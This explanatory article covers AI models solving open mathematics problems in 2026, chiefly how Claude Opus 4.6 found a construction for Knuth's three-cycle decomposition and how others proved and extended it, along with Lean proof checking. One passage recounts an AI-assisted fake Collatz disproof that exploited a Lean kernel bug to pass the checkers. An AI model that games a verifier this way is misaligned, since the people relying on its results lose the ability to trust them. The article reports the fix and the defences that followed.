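# Claude Opus 4.6's solution of Knuth's cycle problem and the other open mathematics problems AI solved in 2026

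## Open problems, AI models and machine-checked proof

In 2026 AI language models solved open problems in mathematics ranging from questions that a handful of people had looked at to the most famous conjecture in the subject. One of the first was a small problem that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, solved in late February by finding a way to split a certain network into three closed routes. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had been looking for a way to do this for several weeks while writing a volume of the textbook series *The Art of Computer Programming*. In *Claude’s Cycles*, Knuth (2026) described the discovery with evident delight and proved that the answer works.

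By late November, the solved problems included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof working with Claude. By then, OpenAI had refuted a well-known conjecture in geometry, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and released hundreds of other results at once.

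### What counts as open

An open problem is a precise mathematical question with no published answer. The Riemann hypothesis fitted that description for 167 years, during which mathematicians wrote hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if it were true. Knuth's question, which came from the answer to a book exercise, was also an open problem. Knuth had solved the smallest case and asked for a generalization, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for the next thirteen sizes. Knuth's account mentions nobody else who had tried the problem before Stappers gave it to Claude.

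A large share of the year's other problems come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the hundreds of questions Paul Erdős posed. Bloom started the list in early 2023 because it was hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten, Quanta Magazine reported. A problem labeled "open" on such a list may already have been solved. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures with that label and resolved 13 of them. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. Scientific American reported that AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, mostly by finding old papers. A problem's age is therefore poor evidence of its difficulty unless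 one also knows how many people worked on it.

### Four kinds of solution

A *construction* is an explicit rule or object that shows a required thing exists. Claude's answer to Knuth, for example, is a short program that picks the next step at every point of the network.

A *counterexample* is a single object that shows a general claim to be false. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted computer-checked proof, gave a simple example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). If Fermat's claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 is stated without excluding zero, then a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 refutes it.

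A *short proof from known methods* combines existing tools, sometimes ones that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. Erdős problem 1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Output from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro suggested using Markov chains, the mathematics of random step-by-step processes, according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). The problem had been open for 60 years. The computation took just over 80 minutes, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

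A *long proof inside a developed theory* needs many definitions and earlier theorems before the main argument can start. The extreme case is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines of computer code.

Constructions and counterexamples are usually easier to check than proofs, because a checker can test the object without knowing how it was found. To test Claude's rule on a network of a given size, a computer starts at one point, follows the rule, and confirms that the route visits every point exactly once before returning to the start. Stappers did this for all odd values of the size parameter from 3 to 101, and the largest of those networks has just over a million points. To check a proof, a checker has to go through the reasoning itself, and a single wrong step can invalidate it. OpenAI retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error.

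The advantage has limits. Knuth wanted a rule for infinitely many sizes, so testing was not enough and somebody had to prove that the rule always works. Some counterexamples are also complicated. Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture concerns how many lines of equal length can be drawn between a given number of dots. No single drawing settles it, because the conjecture is about how fast that number grows. An OpenAI model refuted it with patterns that draw on advanced number theory, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* explained.

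### How a model works as an agent

A language model writes text one *token* at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The output token count covers everything the model writes, including any working before the answer, so it is a rough measure of the computation and money spent on a result.

On its own, such a model can only write text. It becomes an *agent* when surrounding software lets it act. The model writes a program, the software runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes its next step. This repeats until the model finishes or a person stops it.

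Knuth's account illustrates the loop. Claude reached its answer in the 31st of a series of numbered explorations, about an hour after the session began. Stappers had told it to update a file called plan.md after every program run, before doing anything else. Such notes are useful because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a file remains after the session ends. Claude sometimes stopped on errors, and Stappers had to restart it and lost some earlier search results. He also had to remind it every two or three programs to keep the notes.

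An agent can also delegate by describing a smaller task to a *sub-agent*, which works on it with its own tools and notes and then reports back. People can run many agents side by side too. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the startup's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of computer-checkable proof. Most results took far less work. OpenAI's models spent an average of about three hours on each result in the company's October release, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

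### What Lean checks

Nobody can read 43 million lines, and models make plausible-looking mistakes, so much of the year's checking was done in Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematics that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its users write definitions, theorems and proofs in an unambiguous notation. A small program at its core, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. Proofs can cite Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers have built since 2017. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) put the library's size at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines.

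Rewriting a proof in such a language is called formalization, and it used to be slow. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explained that the model followed a 1995 exposition of the argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, so it did not solve an open problem.

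Lean also helps agents find proofs, because it flags a wrong step immediately and the agent can try another. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) described how Axiom's system uses Lean this way. Researchers enter a problem in ordinary English, the model translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. In some cases the whole process took about 24 hours.

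The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about a simple rule for whole numbers, which exploited a flaw in the kernel. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the bug report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The usual defence is to run a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, but the fake disproof also got past an outdated copy of a second checker through an unrelated bug. Since October Lean has shipped with a stronger defence, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof, relative to standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). When Alpöge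 released the Riemann proof, con-leche checked all of it in a little over three minutes on a large machine, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### What people must still check

Lean guarantees the theorem as someone typed it, but people have to judge whether that is the theorem mathematicians had in mind. Buzzard's toy version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how easily the two can differ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the obvious one-line translation is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would reject only an attempted proof.

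The amount of reading this takes depends on the statement and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a single line on top of Mathlib: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that line, as the Lean and Mathlib communities noted in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Axiom's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, is harder to check because about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the final theorem means. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions. Mathematicians can learn to do this reading for ordinary papers. Ten hours of classes were enough for Taylor to check that Lean versions of Taylor's own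 papers were right (*Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026).

Some Lean files do not state the main result of the paper they accompany. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI papers from October that came with Lean code. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Sometimes the original question is unclear. In January, a first Lean proof settled one reading of Erdős problem 728, and people on the website's forum then had to work out which reading was intended. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a Lean system from the company Harmonic, proved the intended version two days later, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

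People must also check that a proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. Anyone can declare a new axiom in Lean, and a false one makes every theorem provable. The keyword "sorry" can also stand in for any missing part of a proof. One command prints every axiom behind a theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists the three standard ones that should appear, and a leftover "sorry" appears as a fourth. For example, *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) describes a file with four fully verified lemmas whose main theorem depends on a single "sorry". The command cannot detect an extra condition in the theorem's statement, so someone has to read the statement too.

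A Lean proof does not show that the written proof beside it is correct. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a draft by ChatGPT that contained a gap. Aristotle found a way around the gap while formalizing the result, and the mathematicians noticed only when they translated the Lean proof back into English. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean proof also do not match. The theorem holds in both cases, but readers should be careful about learning the argument from the paper.

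### From the end of 2025 to November 2026

By the end of 2025, AI models could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and were starting to help with research. Ernest Ryu, for example, used ChatGPT to prove a 42-year-old conjecture about an optimization method, checking and discarding many wrong proofs along the way. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, some results were good enough for professional journals, but none was a major breakthrough.

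The main results of 2026 appear below by month. Most of the dates from May onward come from Williams and from Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

- January: Erdős problem 728. GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) and Aristotle (Harmonic), with Kevin Barreto.
- February: Knuth's cycle problem, odd sizes. Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), with Filip Stappers.
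- March: Knuth's cycle problem, even sizes. GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), with Ho Boon Suan; GPT and Claude together, with Keston Aquino-Michaels.
- Early 2026: Erdős problem 1196. GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI).
- May: Erdős's unit distance conjecture. An internal OpenAI model.
- July: the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. Claude Fable (Anthropic).
- August: ten problems, among them Connes's rigidity conjecture. An internal version of Astra (OpenAI).
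- September: Navier–Stokes blow-up with forcing. OpenAI.
- October: 722 papers across many fields. OpenAI.
- November: a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Levent Alpöge (Anthropic) and Tristan Buckmaster (New York University).
- November: the Riemann hypothesis. Claude (Anthropic), with Levent Alpöge.

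## Knuth's problem and how Claude Opus 4.6 found a construction

Knuth's problem is about a cube of points with one-way arrows between them. For a whole number m, each point, or *vertex*, has a label ijk whose coordinates each run from 0 to m − 1, so there are m³ vertices. Three arrows, or *arcs*, leave every vertex. One adds 1 to i, one to j and one to k, and a coordinate at m − 1 goes back to 0. Knuth calls adding 1 in this way a "bump". When m = 3, for example, the arcs from 021 lead to 121, 001 and 022.

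A *digraph* is a set of vertices joined by one-way arcs. A *Hamiltonian cycle* is a closed route along the arcs that visits every vertex exactly once. Knuth's digraph has 3m³ arcs and each Hamiltonian cycle uses m³ of them, so three cycles could in principle use every arc exactly once. Dividing the arcs this way is called a *Hamilton decomposition*. Knuth wanted a single recipe that produces the three cycles for every m greater than 2.

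One Hamiltonian cycle is easy to write down for any m. Finding three is much harder because they must divide the arcs among them, and a change that fixes one cycle usually breaks another.

### A problem several weeks old

Knuth posts drafts of *The Art of Computer Programming* online and asks readers for help with them. His December 2025 draft, *Hamiltonian Paths and Cycles* (2025), lists exercises that he rates as research problems and also points to unsolved questions in the answers to other exercises. According to Knuth, the cycle problem appeared in one of those answers.

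Only a few cases had answers. For m = 2, the digraph is an ordinary cube with an arrow in each direction along every edge, and Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider proved in 1982 that it has no Hamilton decomposition. Knuth built a decomposition for m = 3 by hand, according to *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), a report on Knuth's December 3 lecture at Stanford. Filip Stappers then found decompositions by computer for every m from 4 to 16. The largest of these digraphs has 4,096 vertices and 12,288 arcs.

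Stappers's results made it very likely that decompositions exist for all m above 2. They did not give Knuth a general construction, because a solution for m = 16 is a long list of arcs, with no instructions for m = 17. Knuth had missed a 2025 paper by Iren Darijani, Babak Miraftab and Dave Witte Morris on a related question, about Hamiltonian paths (routes that need not return to their start) that share no arcs. That paper does not solve his problem.

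Some accounts made the problem much older than it was. logdew's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solved a 30-Year Problem* (2026) claimed that Knuth had been working on it for decades, and slides from ICTP (2026) described it as open for years. Knuth's own note gives the time as several weeks, and Faisal reported the same from the December lecture. The only old part is the 1982 result for m = 2. Claude therefore answered a new question that one of the best people in the field had failed to answer in a few weeks and that hardly anyone else had tried.

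Knuth dated his note February 28, 2026, and wrote that he had heard the news the day before, about three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. He put the note on his Stanford website and calls it an "unpublication" in *Recent News* (2026). He revised it several times in March, adding results that other people sent him, and the last revision is dated March 16. Willison (2026) quoted the opening lines on March 3, and Daring Fireball's *Donald Knuth on Claude Opus Solving a Computer Science Problem* (2026) repeated them five days later.

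### What Stappers did

Stappers had the idea of giving the problem to Claude, and he used Knuth's exact statement of it. In that statement, Knuth defines the digraph in one sentence and asks for a general decomposition for all m > 2, without hinting at a method or mentioning that anyone had found solutions for particular sizes.

During the session of about an hour, Stappers also had to restart Claude after errors and keep reminding it to update its notes. Knuth calls this "guidance/coaching", but he reports no mathematical suggestion from Stappers during that hour. The notes may still have helped with the mathematics, since the breakthrough came when Claude returned to a solution it had found ten explorations earlier. Stappers later coached OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as well. In May, he and Tomas Rokicki used it to find three improvements to an older note of Knuth's, as Knuth announced on his news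 page.

The history of the 31 explorations comes from Claude's descriptions of its work, which Knuth quotes and comments on. Anyone can test the answer by running the final program, so the evidence for the answer is stronger than the evidence for how the search went.

### Explorations 1 to 14: formulas, brute force and a serpentine

Claude started by restating the problem. Directions 0, 1 and 2 mean "bump i", "bump j" and "bump k", and the cycles are also numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each vertex gets a three-digit code that lists the direction each cycle takes when leaving that vertex. The code 210, for instance, sends cycle 0 along k, cycle 1 along j and cycle 2 along i.

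If every code is a *permutation* of 0, 1 and 2 (the three digits in some order), then each arc belongs to exactly one cycle. The remaining task is to choose the codes so that each cycle visits all m³ vertices before it closes. Each vertex can have any of six permutations, so even m = 3, with 27 vertices, allows 6²⁷ choices, or about 10²¹.

Claude first looked for a simple formula. It allowed only the codes 012, 120 and 201, which are rotations of one another, and chose among them by the remainder when ai + bj + ck is divided by 3, for various constants a, b and c. It also tried quadratic versions, but none of the formulas worked.

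Claude's second exploration was a brute-force search in the case m = 3. It used a *depth-first search*, which fills in the codes one vertex at a time and backs up whenever it hits a contradiction. Claude found this too slow without a better way to rule out bad choices early.

In exploration 3, Claude turned to a two-dimensional version of the problem, an m × m grid with two arcs from each vertex. One Hamiltonian cycle bumps the first coordinate m − 1 times, then the second coordinate once, and repeats this m times. For m = 3 the route is 00, 10, 20, 21, 01, 11, 12, 22, 02 and back to 00. The unused arcs form another Hamiltonian cycle, because swapping the two coordinates turns one route into the other. Claude called the pattern a "serpentine". Knuth was impressed that Claude had recognized the grid as a Cayley digraph, a standard object in algebra whose arcs come from applying a few fixed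 moves repeatedly.

In exploration 4, Claude took the obvious next step and wrote down a three-dimensional serpentine cycle. The cycle runs through a whole m × m layer, increases the third coordinate by one, and continues in the next layer. Claude's formula contained a small error, which Knuth corrected. He also pointed out that the sequence is a classical one that appears in an earlier volume of his book. Claude then deleted this cycle from the digraph and tried to split the rest into two more cycles.

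This plan can work well on other problems. E. Weisstein used it to divide the edges of a 64-vertex network in Knuth's December draft into three Hamiltonian cycles, and it took only a few tries to remove one cycle at random and split the remaining edges into two more. In Claude's digraph, the leftover arcs were much less flexible. Two arcs leave each vertex and two enter it, so giving the arc from v to w to one cycle forces the other arc out of v and the other arc into w onto the other cycle, and those arcs then force more. Claude described the structure as rigid. In exploration 5, Claude found some cycles in it, but they did not fit together.

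Claude then tried several other ideas, including a closer look at the vertices where i + j + k leaves remainder m − 1 when divided by m. Nothing looked promising until exploration 15.

### Explorations 15 to 25: fibers and random search

The useful idea was to group the vertices by their coordinate sum. Let s be the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. Every arc adds 1 to one coordinate modulo m, so it also adds 1 to s modulo m. Claude called the set of vertices with a given s a *fiber*. There are m fibers with m² vertices each, and every arc leads from one fiber to the next. For example, when m = 3, all three arcs from 012 go from fiber 0 to fiber 1.

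Within a fiber, i and j determine k, so each vertex can be described by its position (i, j) on an m × m grid. Bumping i or j moves one place in that direction on the grid, and bumping k leaves the position unchanged. A cycle returns to its starting fiber after m steps, usually at a different position. The cycle's *return map* takes each position in a fiber to the position where the cycle next meets that fiber. The cycle is Hamiltonian exactly when its return map runs through all m² positions in a single loop.

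They also make some failures easy to understand. If the code is constant within each fiber, the return map shifts every position by the same amount. Repeating that shift m times leads back to the start, so the route visits at most m of the m² positions. The code must therefore vary within at least one fiber. Claude tried a rule with constant codes in exploration 15, and it failed.

Claude also ran a random local search, which found solutions for m = 3 but no pattern that carried over to other sizes. By exploration 18 it had turned the fiber description into a working program. An exhaustive search for m = 3, the case that had been too slow in exploration 2, now found a decomposition in a tenth of a second, after 10,932 steps. In the new solution all nine vertices of fiber 0 had the same code.

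In exploration 20, Claude used *simulated annealing* for m = 4, which starts from a random candidate and makes small random changes. It keeps improvements and occasionally accepts a worse candidate so that the search does not get stuck. One fiber again came out uniform.

Claude therefore combined the two ideas in exploration 21, using one code throughout fiber 0 and a version of the flat serpentine in all the other fibers. This looked promising only for odd m. After a long run of annealing experiments, exploration 24 produced solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8, but Stappers had already found solutions for those sizes, and Claude could not see a rule behind its own. After exploration 25 it wrote that annealing "can find solutions but cannot give a general construction" and that it needed "pure math".

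That diagnosis was sound, because each search returned a valid table of codes for one value of m. There are many valid tables, and you usually can't work out from a random one how to write the table for the next size up.

### Explorations 26 to 31: a near miss and an old solution

Claude then tried to work without fibers and think directly about what makes a route Hamiltonian. It came close in exploration 27, where it took the three-dimensional serpentine as cycle 0 and made cycles 1 and 2 by rotating the roles of i, j and k. All three were Hamiltonian for every m from 3 to 9, but they sometimes used the same arc. These conflicts occurred at only 3(m − 1) vertices (24 of 729 for m = 9), all in the last fiber, s = m − 1.

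Claude could not repair the conflicts. In exploration 29 it worked out why many natural repairs were bound to fail, and concluded that rotating one route and patching a single fiber would not work. This negative result was useful because it meant giving up on a solution in which the three cycles are rotated copies of each other, and the construction Claude eventually found doesn't have that symmetry.

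In exploration 30, Claude went back to a solution that annealing had found in exploration 20 and checked which coordinates the codes depended on. In fiber 0 the code depended only on j, and in fibers 1 and 2 it depended only on i. A few short conditions could therefore replace a table with a separate entry for every vertex, and conditions of that sort make sense for any m.

In exploration 31, Claude turned them into a Python program, which produced correct decompositions for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and announced success. Stappers then ran the program for every odd m from 3 to 101 before telling Knuth.

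Random search supplied the example, even though Claude had dismissed that method five explorations earlier. The work on fibers helped Claude interpret the example. Knuth later showed that hundreds of constructions of this general kind exist for odd m, and he credited Claude with finding one "by deducing where to look".

### The rule

Knuth simplified the program, and his version is short enough to state in full. At the vertex ijk, first work out s. If s = 0, check whether j equals m − 1. If s = m − 1, check whether i equals 0. For every other value of s, check whether i equals m − 1. The answer fixes which coordinate each cycle bumps:

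| Fiber | Condition | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | j ≠ m − 1 | k | j | i |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | i ≠ m − 1 | j | i | k |
| s = m − 1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1 | i ≠ 0 | j | k | i |

Each row contains i, j and k once each, so no two cycles take the same arc. At the vertex 000, for example, the second row applies, so when m = 3, cycle 0 goes to 001, cycle 1 to 010 and cycle 2 to 100.

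The table's six rows cover every odd m because the rule is the same for all fibers between the first and the last. There is only one such fiber when m = 3, and there are more for larger m.

To see the rule at work, follow cycle 0 for m = 3. Knuth starts it at 022, the vertex where i has just become 0:

| Vertex | s | Cycle 0 bumps | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 022 | 1 | j | 002 |
| 002 | 2 | k | 000 |
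| 000 | 0 | k | 001 |
| 001 | 1 | j | 011 |
| 011 | 2 | k | 012 |
| 012 | 0 | k | 010 |
| 010 | 1 | j | 020 |
| 020 | 2 | k | 021 |
| 021 | 0 | i | 121 |

The first column contains each of the nine vertices with i = 0 once. Cycle 0 can bump i only when s = 0 and j = m − 1, which first happens here at the ninth vertex. The cycle then visits the nine vertices with i = 1, followed by the nine with i = 2. The last vertex is 222, where bumping i leads back to 022 and closes the cycle after 27 steps.

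Claude did not prove that this works for every odd m. Knuth supplied the proof himself.

### Stuck on even m

Knuth had asked for every m above 2, and Claude had solved the problem only for odd m. Its rule doesn't extend to even m. When m = 4, for example, cycle 0 starts at 000, goes through 001, 011, 021, 022, 023, 033 and 003, and returns to 000 after 8 steps instead of the required 64.

The cause is the parity of m. While i = 0, the route bumps j exactly m − 2 times between consecutive visits to fiber 0, which has the same effect as moving j back by 2. Steps of 2 around a circle of m values reach all of them if m is odd, but only half of them if m is even. In the example, the route visits fiber 0 only with j = 0 and j = 2, so it never arrives there with j = 3, which would have let it move on to the next value of i.

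After Claude found a construction for odd m, Stappers asked it to continue with the even case. It made no progress, and eventually it could no longer write and run its test programs correctly. Stappers found this "very weird" and stopped the search.

Stappers tried again on March 2, for about four hours. Claude got further this time but again found no general construction. Its final program set up part of a solution using fibers, much as in the odd case, and then ran a search for the rest. This method can find a decomposition for one even m at a time, which Stappers's own searches had already done for m up to 16. He told Knuth that Claude had spent the last part of the session mostly on making the search faster when it should have been looking for a construction. Claude had recognized this same dead end after exploration 25 of the first session.

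Stappers did give technical advice in this second attempt. He suggested CP-SAT, a solver in Google's open-source toolkit OR-Tools, because it has a built-in way to require that a set of arcs form a single circuit. The solver found solutions within seconds, but each still covered only one size. Other people settled the even case within days.

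## Proving the construction and finishing the remaining cases

Stappers tested Claude's rule only up to m = 101, which left infinitely many odd sizes without a proof. Knuth's March 2 version of the note, dated three days after he heard the news, contains a proof that covers them. The proof uses no advanced mathematics; Knuth follows each cycle through the digraph and counts its vertices.

### Why the first cycle works

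Cycle 0 increments i only at vertices with s = 0 and j = m − 1, and there is exactly one such vertex for each value of i. To be Hamiltonian, the cycle must therefore visit all m² vertices with i = 0 in one stretch, ending at the one where it increments i, then do the same for i = 1, and so on.

The stretch with i = 0 begins at the vertex 0(m−1)2, where s = 1. The rule bumps j until s reaches m − 1 and then bumps k, so the route reaches fiber 0 at 0(m−3)3. If this vertex is not the exit, the rule bumps k once, j m − 2 times, and k once more, which returns the route to fiber 0. So each lap through the m fibers adds 2 to k.

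Fiber 0 has m vertices with i = 0, one for each value of k, because j + k must be a multiple of m. The exit is the one with k = 1. When m = 5, the values of k on successive visits are 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1, so every value comes up and the exit comes last. The same happens for every odd m, since steps of 2 reach every value modulo an odd number. Two laps cannot share a vertex, since the rule would take both from that vertex to the same vertex in fiber 0. The m laps of m vertices each therefore cover all m² vertices with i = 0.

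The other stretches are easier. When 0 < i < m − 1, each lap bumps k once and j the other m − 1 times, so j goes down by 1 modulo m. When i = m − 1, each lap bumps j once, so j goes up by 1. In both cases j takes every value and reaches m − 1 last, whether m is odd or even. The final exit leads back to 0(m−1)2, which closes the cycle after m³ steps.

Only the stretch with i = 0 depends on m being odd. When m is even, the steps of 2 miss half of the vertices in that stretch, and the missed vertices form a separate loop. For m = 4, this is the 8-step loop through 000 described earlier, and the other 56 vertices form a second loop.

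Knuth handles the other two cycles in a short appendix, and both have the same weakness as cycle 0. In cycle 1, i goes down by 2 per lap. In cycle 2, i mostly goes up by 2 per lap, and j later moves by 2 as well. So repairing cycle 0 alone would not have made Claude's rule work for even m.

### 760 rules like Claude's

Claude's rule depends only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, m − 1 or something in between. Knuth calls any decomposition with this property "Claude-like", and he then asked how many others there are. When m = 3, the only value in between is 1, so a Claude-like rule for m = 3 determines the rule for every larger m, with each in-between value treated as a 1.

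For example, when m = 5, the vertex 301 has i = 3, j = 0 and s = 4. These values correspond to i = 1, j = 0 and s = 2 when m = 3. Only the vertex 101 has those values in the smaller digraph, so each cycle bumps the same coordinate at 301 as at 101.

Stretching a cycle like this often fails. One of Knuth's examples is Hamiltonian for m = 3 but gives a loop of 75 vertices for m = 5, where a Hamiltonian cycle would have 125. There are 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3. Of these, 1,012 stretch to Hamiltonian cycles for m = 5, and 996 of those also do so for m = 7. The same 996 work for every odd m.

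Because of the codes, the three cycles never share an arc, so each one only needs to be Hamiltonian. The decomposition therefore works for all odd m exactly when its three cycles for m = 3 are all among the 996. This reduces a question about infinitely many sizes to a finite search on 27 vertices. Knuth set up the search as an exact cover problem, in which three cycles chosen from a list must together use every arc exactly once. He found 4,554 decompositions for m = 3, and 760 of them use only cycles that generalize to all odd m.

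So about one in six solutions for m = 3 extends to every odd m. In hindsight, the odd case looks easier than Knuth's several weeks of work suggest. He had a solution for m = 3 from the start, and a dozen random ones would very probably have included one that extends to every odd m. But someone first had to notice that i, j and s were the right quantities to look at, and Claude did this.

### A Lean proof and a simpler rule

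Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, formalized Knuth's proof and posted the result by March 4. Knuth heard about it from Kevin Buzzard and was glad to have the proof checked, because he had "been getting more errorprone lately". His appendix contained an error at the time (m + 1 instead of m − 1 in the description of cycle 1), but it didn't affect the construction.

Knuth had looked through several of the 760 decompositions for a nicer one than Claude's without finding any. Maximilian Reitbauer then sent him a rule that ignores i completely:

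| Fiber | Condition | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| s = 0 | j ≠ m − 1 | i | k | j |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | none | i | j | k |
| s = m − 1 | j = 0 | j | i | k |
| s = m − 1 | j ≠ 0 | j | k | i |

In all but two fibers, each cycle only increments its own coordinate. Knuth thinks this is probably the simplest rule to compute. The rule is number 369 on his list of 760, and he wrote that he would have found it himself if he had gone through the list carefully. Reitbauer told Knuth on March 6 that he had found the proof by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

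That proof, in *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, uses return maps. In cycle 0, each lap through the fibers raises j by 1 and leaves i + j unchanged, except that i + j drops by 1 whenever j goes from m − 1 back to 0. The pair (j, i + j) behaves like a two-digit counter, with j running through all its values before i + j changes, so it takes all m² combinations before repeating, for any m. Cycle 2 behaves like the same kind of counter.

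Only the proof for cycle 1 needs m to be odd, because each lap lowers j by 2 and m laps raise i by 2. For even m, Reitbauer's rule therefore still gives two Hamiltonian cycles, but cycle 1 splits into two loops of equal length.

### Even m

On March 4, Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, sent him the first general rule for even m, a program that GPT-5.3-codex had generated for m ≥ 8. Ho had tested it for every even m from 8 to 200 and for random even values between 400 and 2,000. For m = 2,000, the digraph has 8 billion vertices. The pattern was much more complicated than in the odd case, and Knuth reports that Ho expected a proof by hand to be "far more chaotic".

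Ho then gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had just released. He asked for a rigorous proof that the program always works, some insight into why it works, and any simpler constructions. The model produced a 14-page paper, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude's Cycles* (2026), which Knuth calls "apparently flawless". Ho said he had not edited it.

The paper made the rule look less chaotic by showing that in every fiber except the last two, cycle 0 bumps i, cycle 1 bumps j and cycle 2 bumps k. All the complications are in fibers m − 2 and m − 1, which together form what the paper calls a "splice gadget". In each cycle, the gadget joins what would otherwise be many short, separate loops.

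To prove this, GPT-5.4 Pro reduced the problem twice. It first replaced the m³ vertices with the m² positions of fiber 0, as in Claude's analysis. It then chose one row of m positions and worked out where the route next meets that row. In cycle 1, all but one of these positions lead straight to the next position in the row. The last one starts a long excursion that goes through all the other rows and returns to the beginning of the row. Cycles 0 and 2 each have three excursions, which divide the other rows among them. The last step is to check that the m positions in the chosen row form a single loop. For cycles 0 and 2, the details depend on whether m/2 is odd or even.

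The rule starts at m = 8, but Stappers and Claude had already found solutions for m = 4 and m = 6. By March 6, a week after Knuth learned of Claude's answer, a decomposition was known for every m above 2.

Keston Aquino-Michaels worked with two agents that shared their data, one based on GPT and one on Claude. They produced another rule for odd m and a rule for even m that Knuth describes as elegant and considerably simpler than the one from GPT-5.3-codex. Aquino-Michaels also found the 2025 paper on Hamiltonian paths that Knuth had missed. Knuth most liked Aquino-Michaels's analysis of how the two models had worked together, which he thought could matter for solving other problems.

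*Stellar Colosseum*, a paper by Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) on a Google system for long proofs, reports that the simpler rule for even m came without a general proof, although computer checks had covered it up to m = 2,000. AI-written proof drafts of 46 and 75 pages came later. In an August 31 post, Google (2026) listed "Knuth's Cycles Conjecture" among the open problems its agents had solved and mentioned a check in Lean. Knuth's question had been answered almost six months earlier, but the simpler rule had still lacked a proof.

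### Why nobody could patch the odd rules

Knuth ended the March 6 version of his note by asking readers to continue without him, because he had a book to write. Sanghyun Park, a mathematician at Yonsei University in South Korea, was already preparing a paper on the same problem when Knuth's note came out. *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (Park, 2026) gives a self-contained proof for every m ≥ 3, with a Lean formalization.

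Park's paper also explains why a small change could not fix a near miss like Reitbauer's. The obvious repair is a swap, in which two of the cycles exchange their arcs at some set of vertices. A swap is valid if each of the two cycles still enters and leaves every vertex exactly once. Park found a quantity that no valid swap can change. For even m, this quantity is the parity of the total number of loops in the three cycles, so a valid swap can join or split loops but cannot change an even total to an odd one or the reverse.

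The simplest starting point is the rule in which cycle 0 always bumps i, cycle 1 always bumps j and cycle 2 always bumps k. Each cycle then consists of m² loops of length m, which makes 3m² loops in total, an even number when m is even. A Hamilton decomposition has exactly three loops, an odd number, so no series of swaps can turn this starting point into a Hamilton decomposition when m is even.

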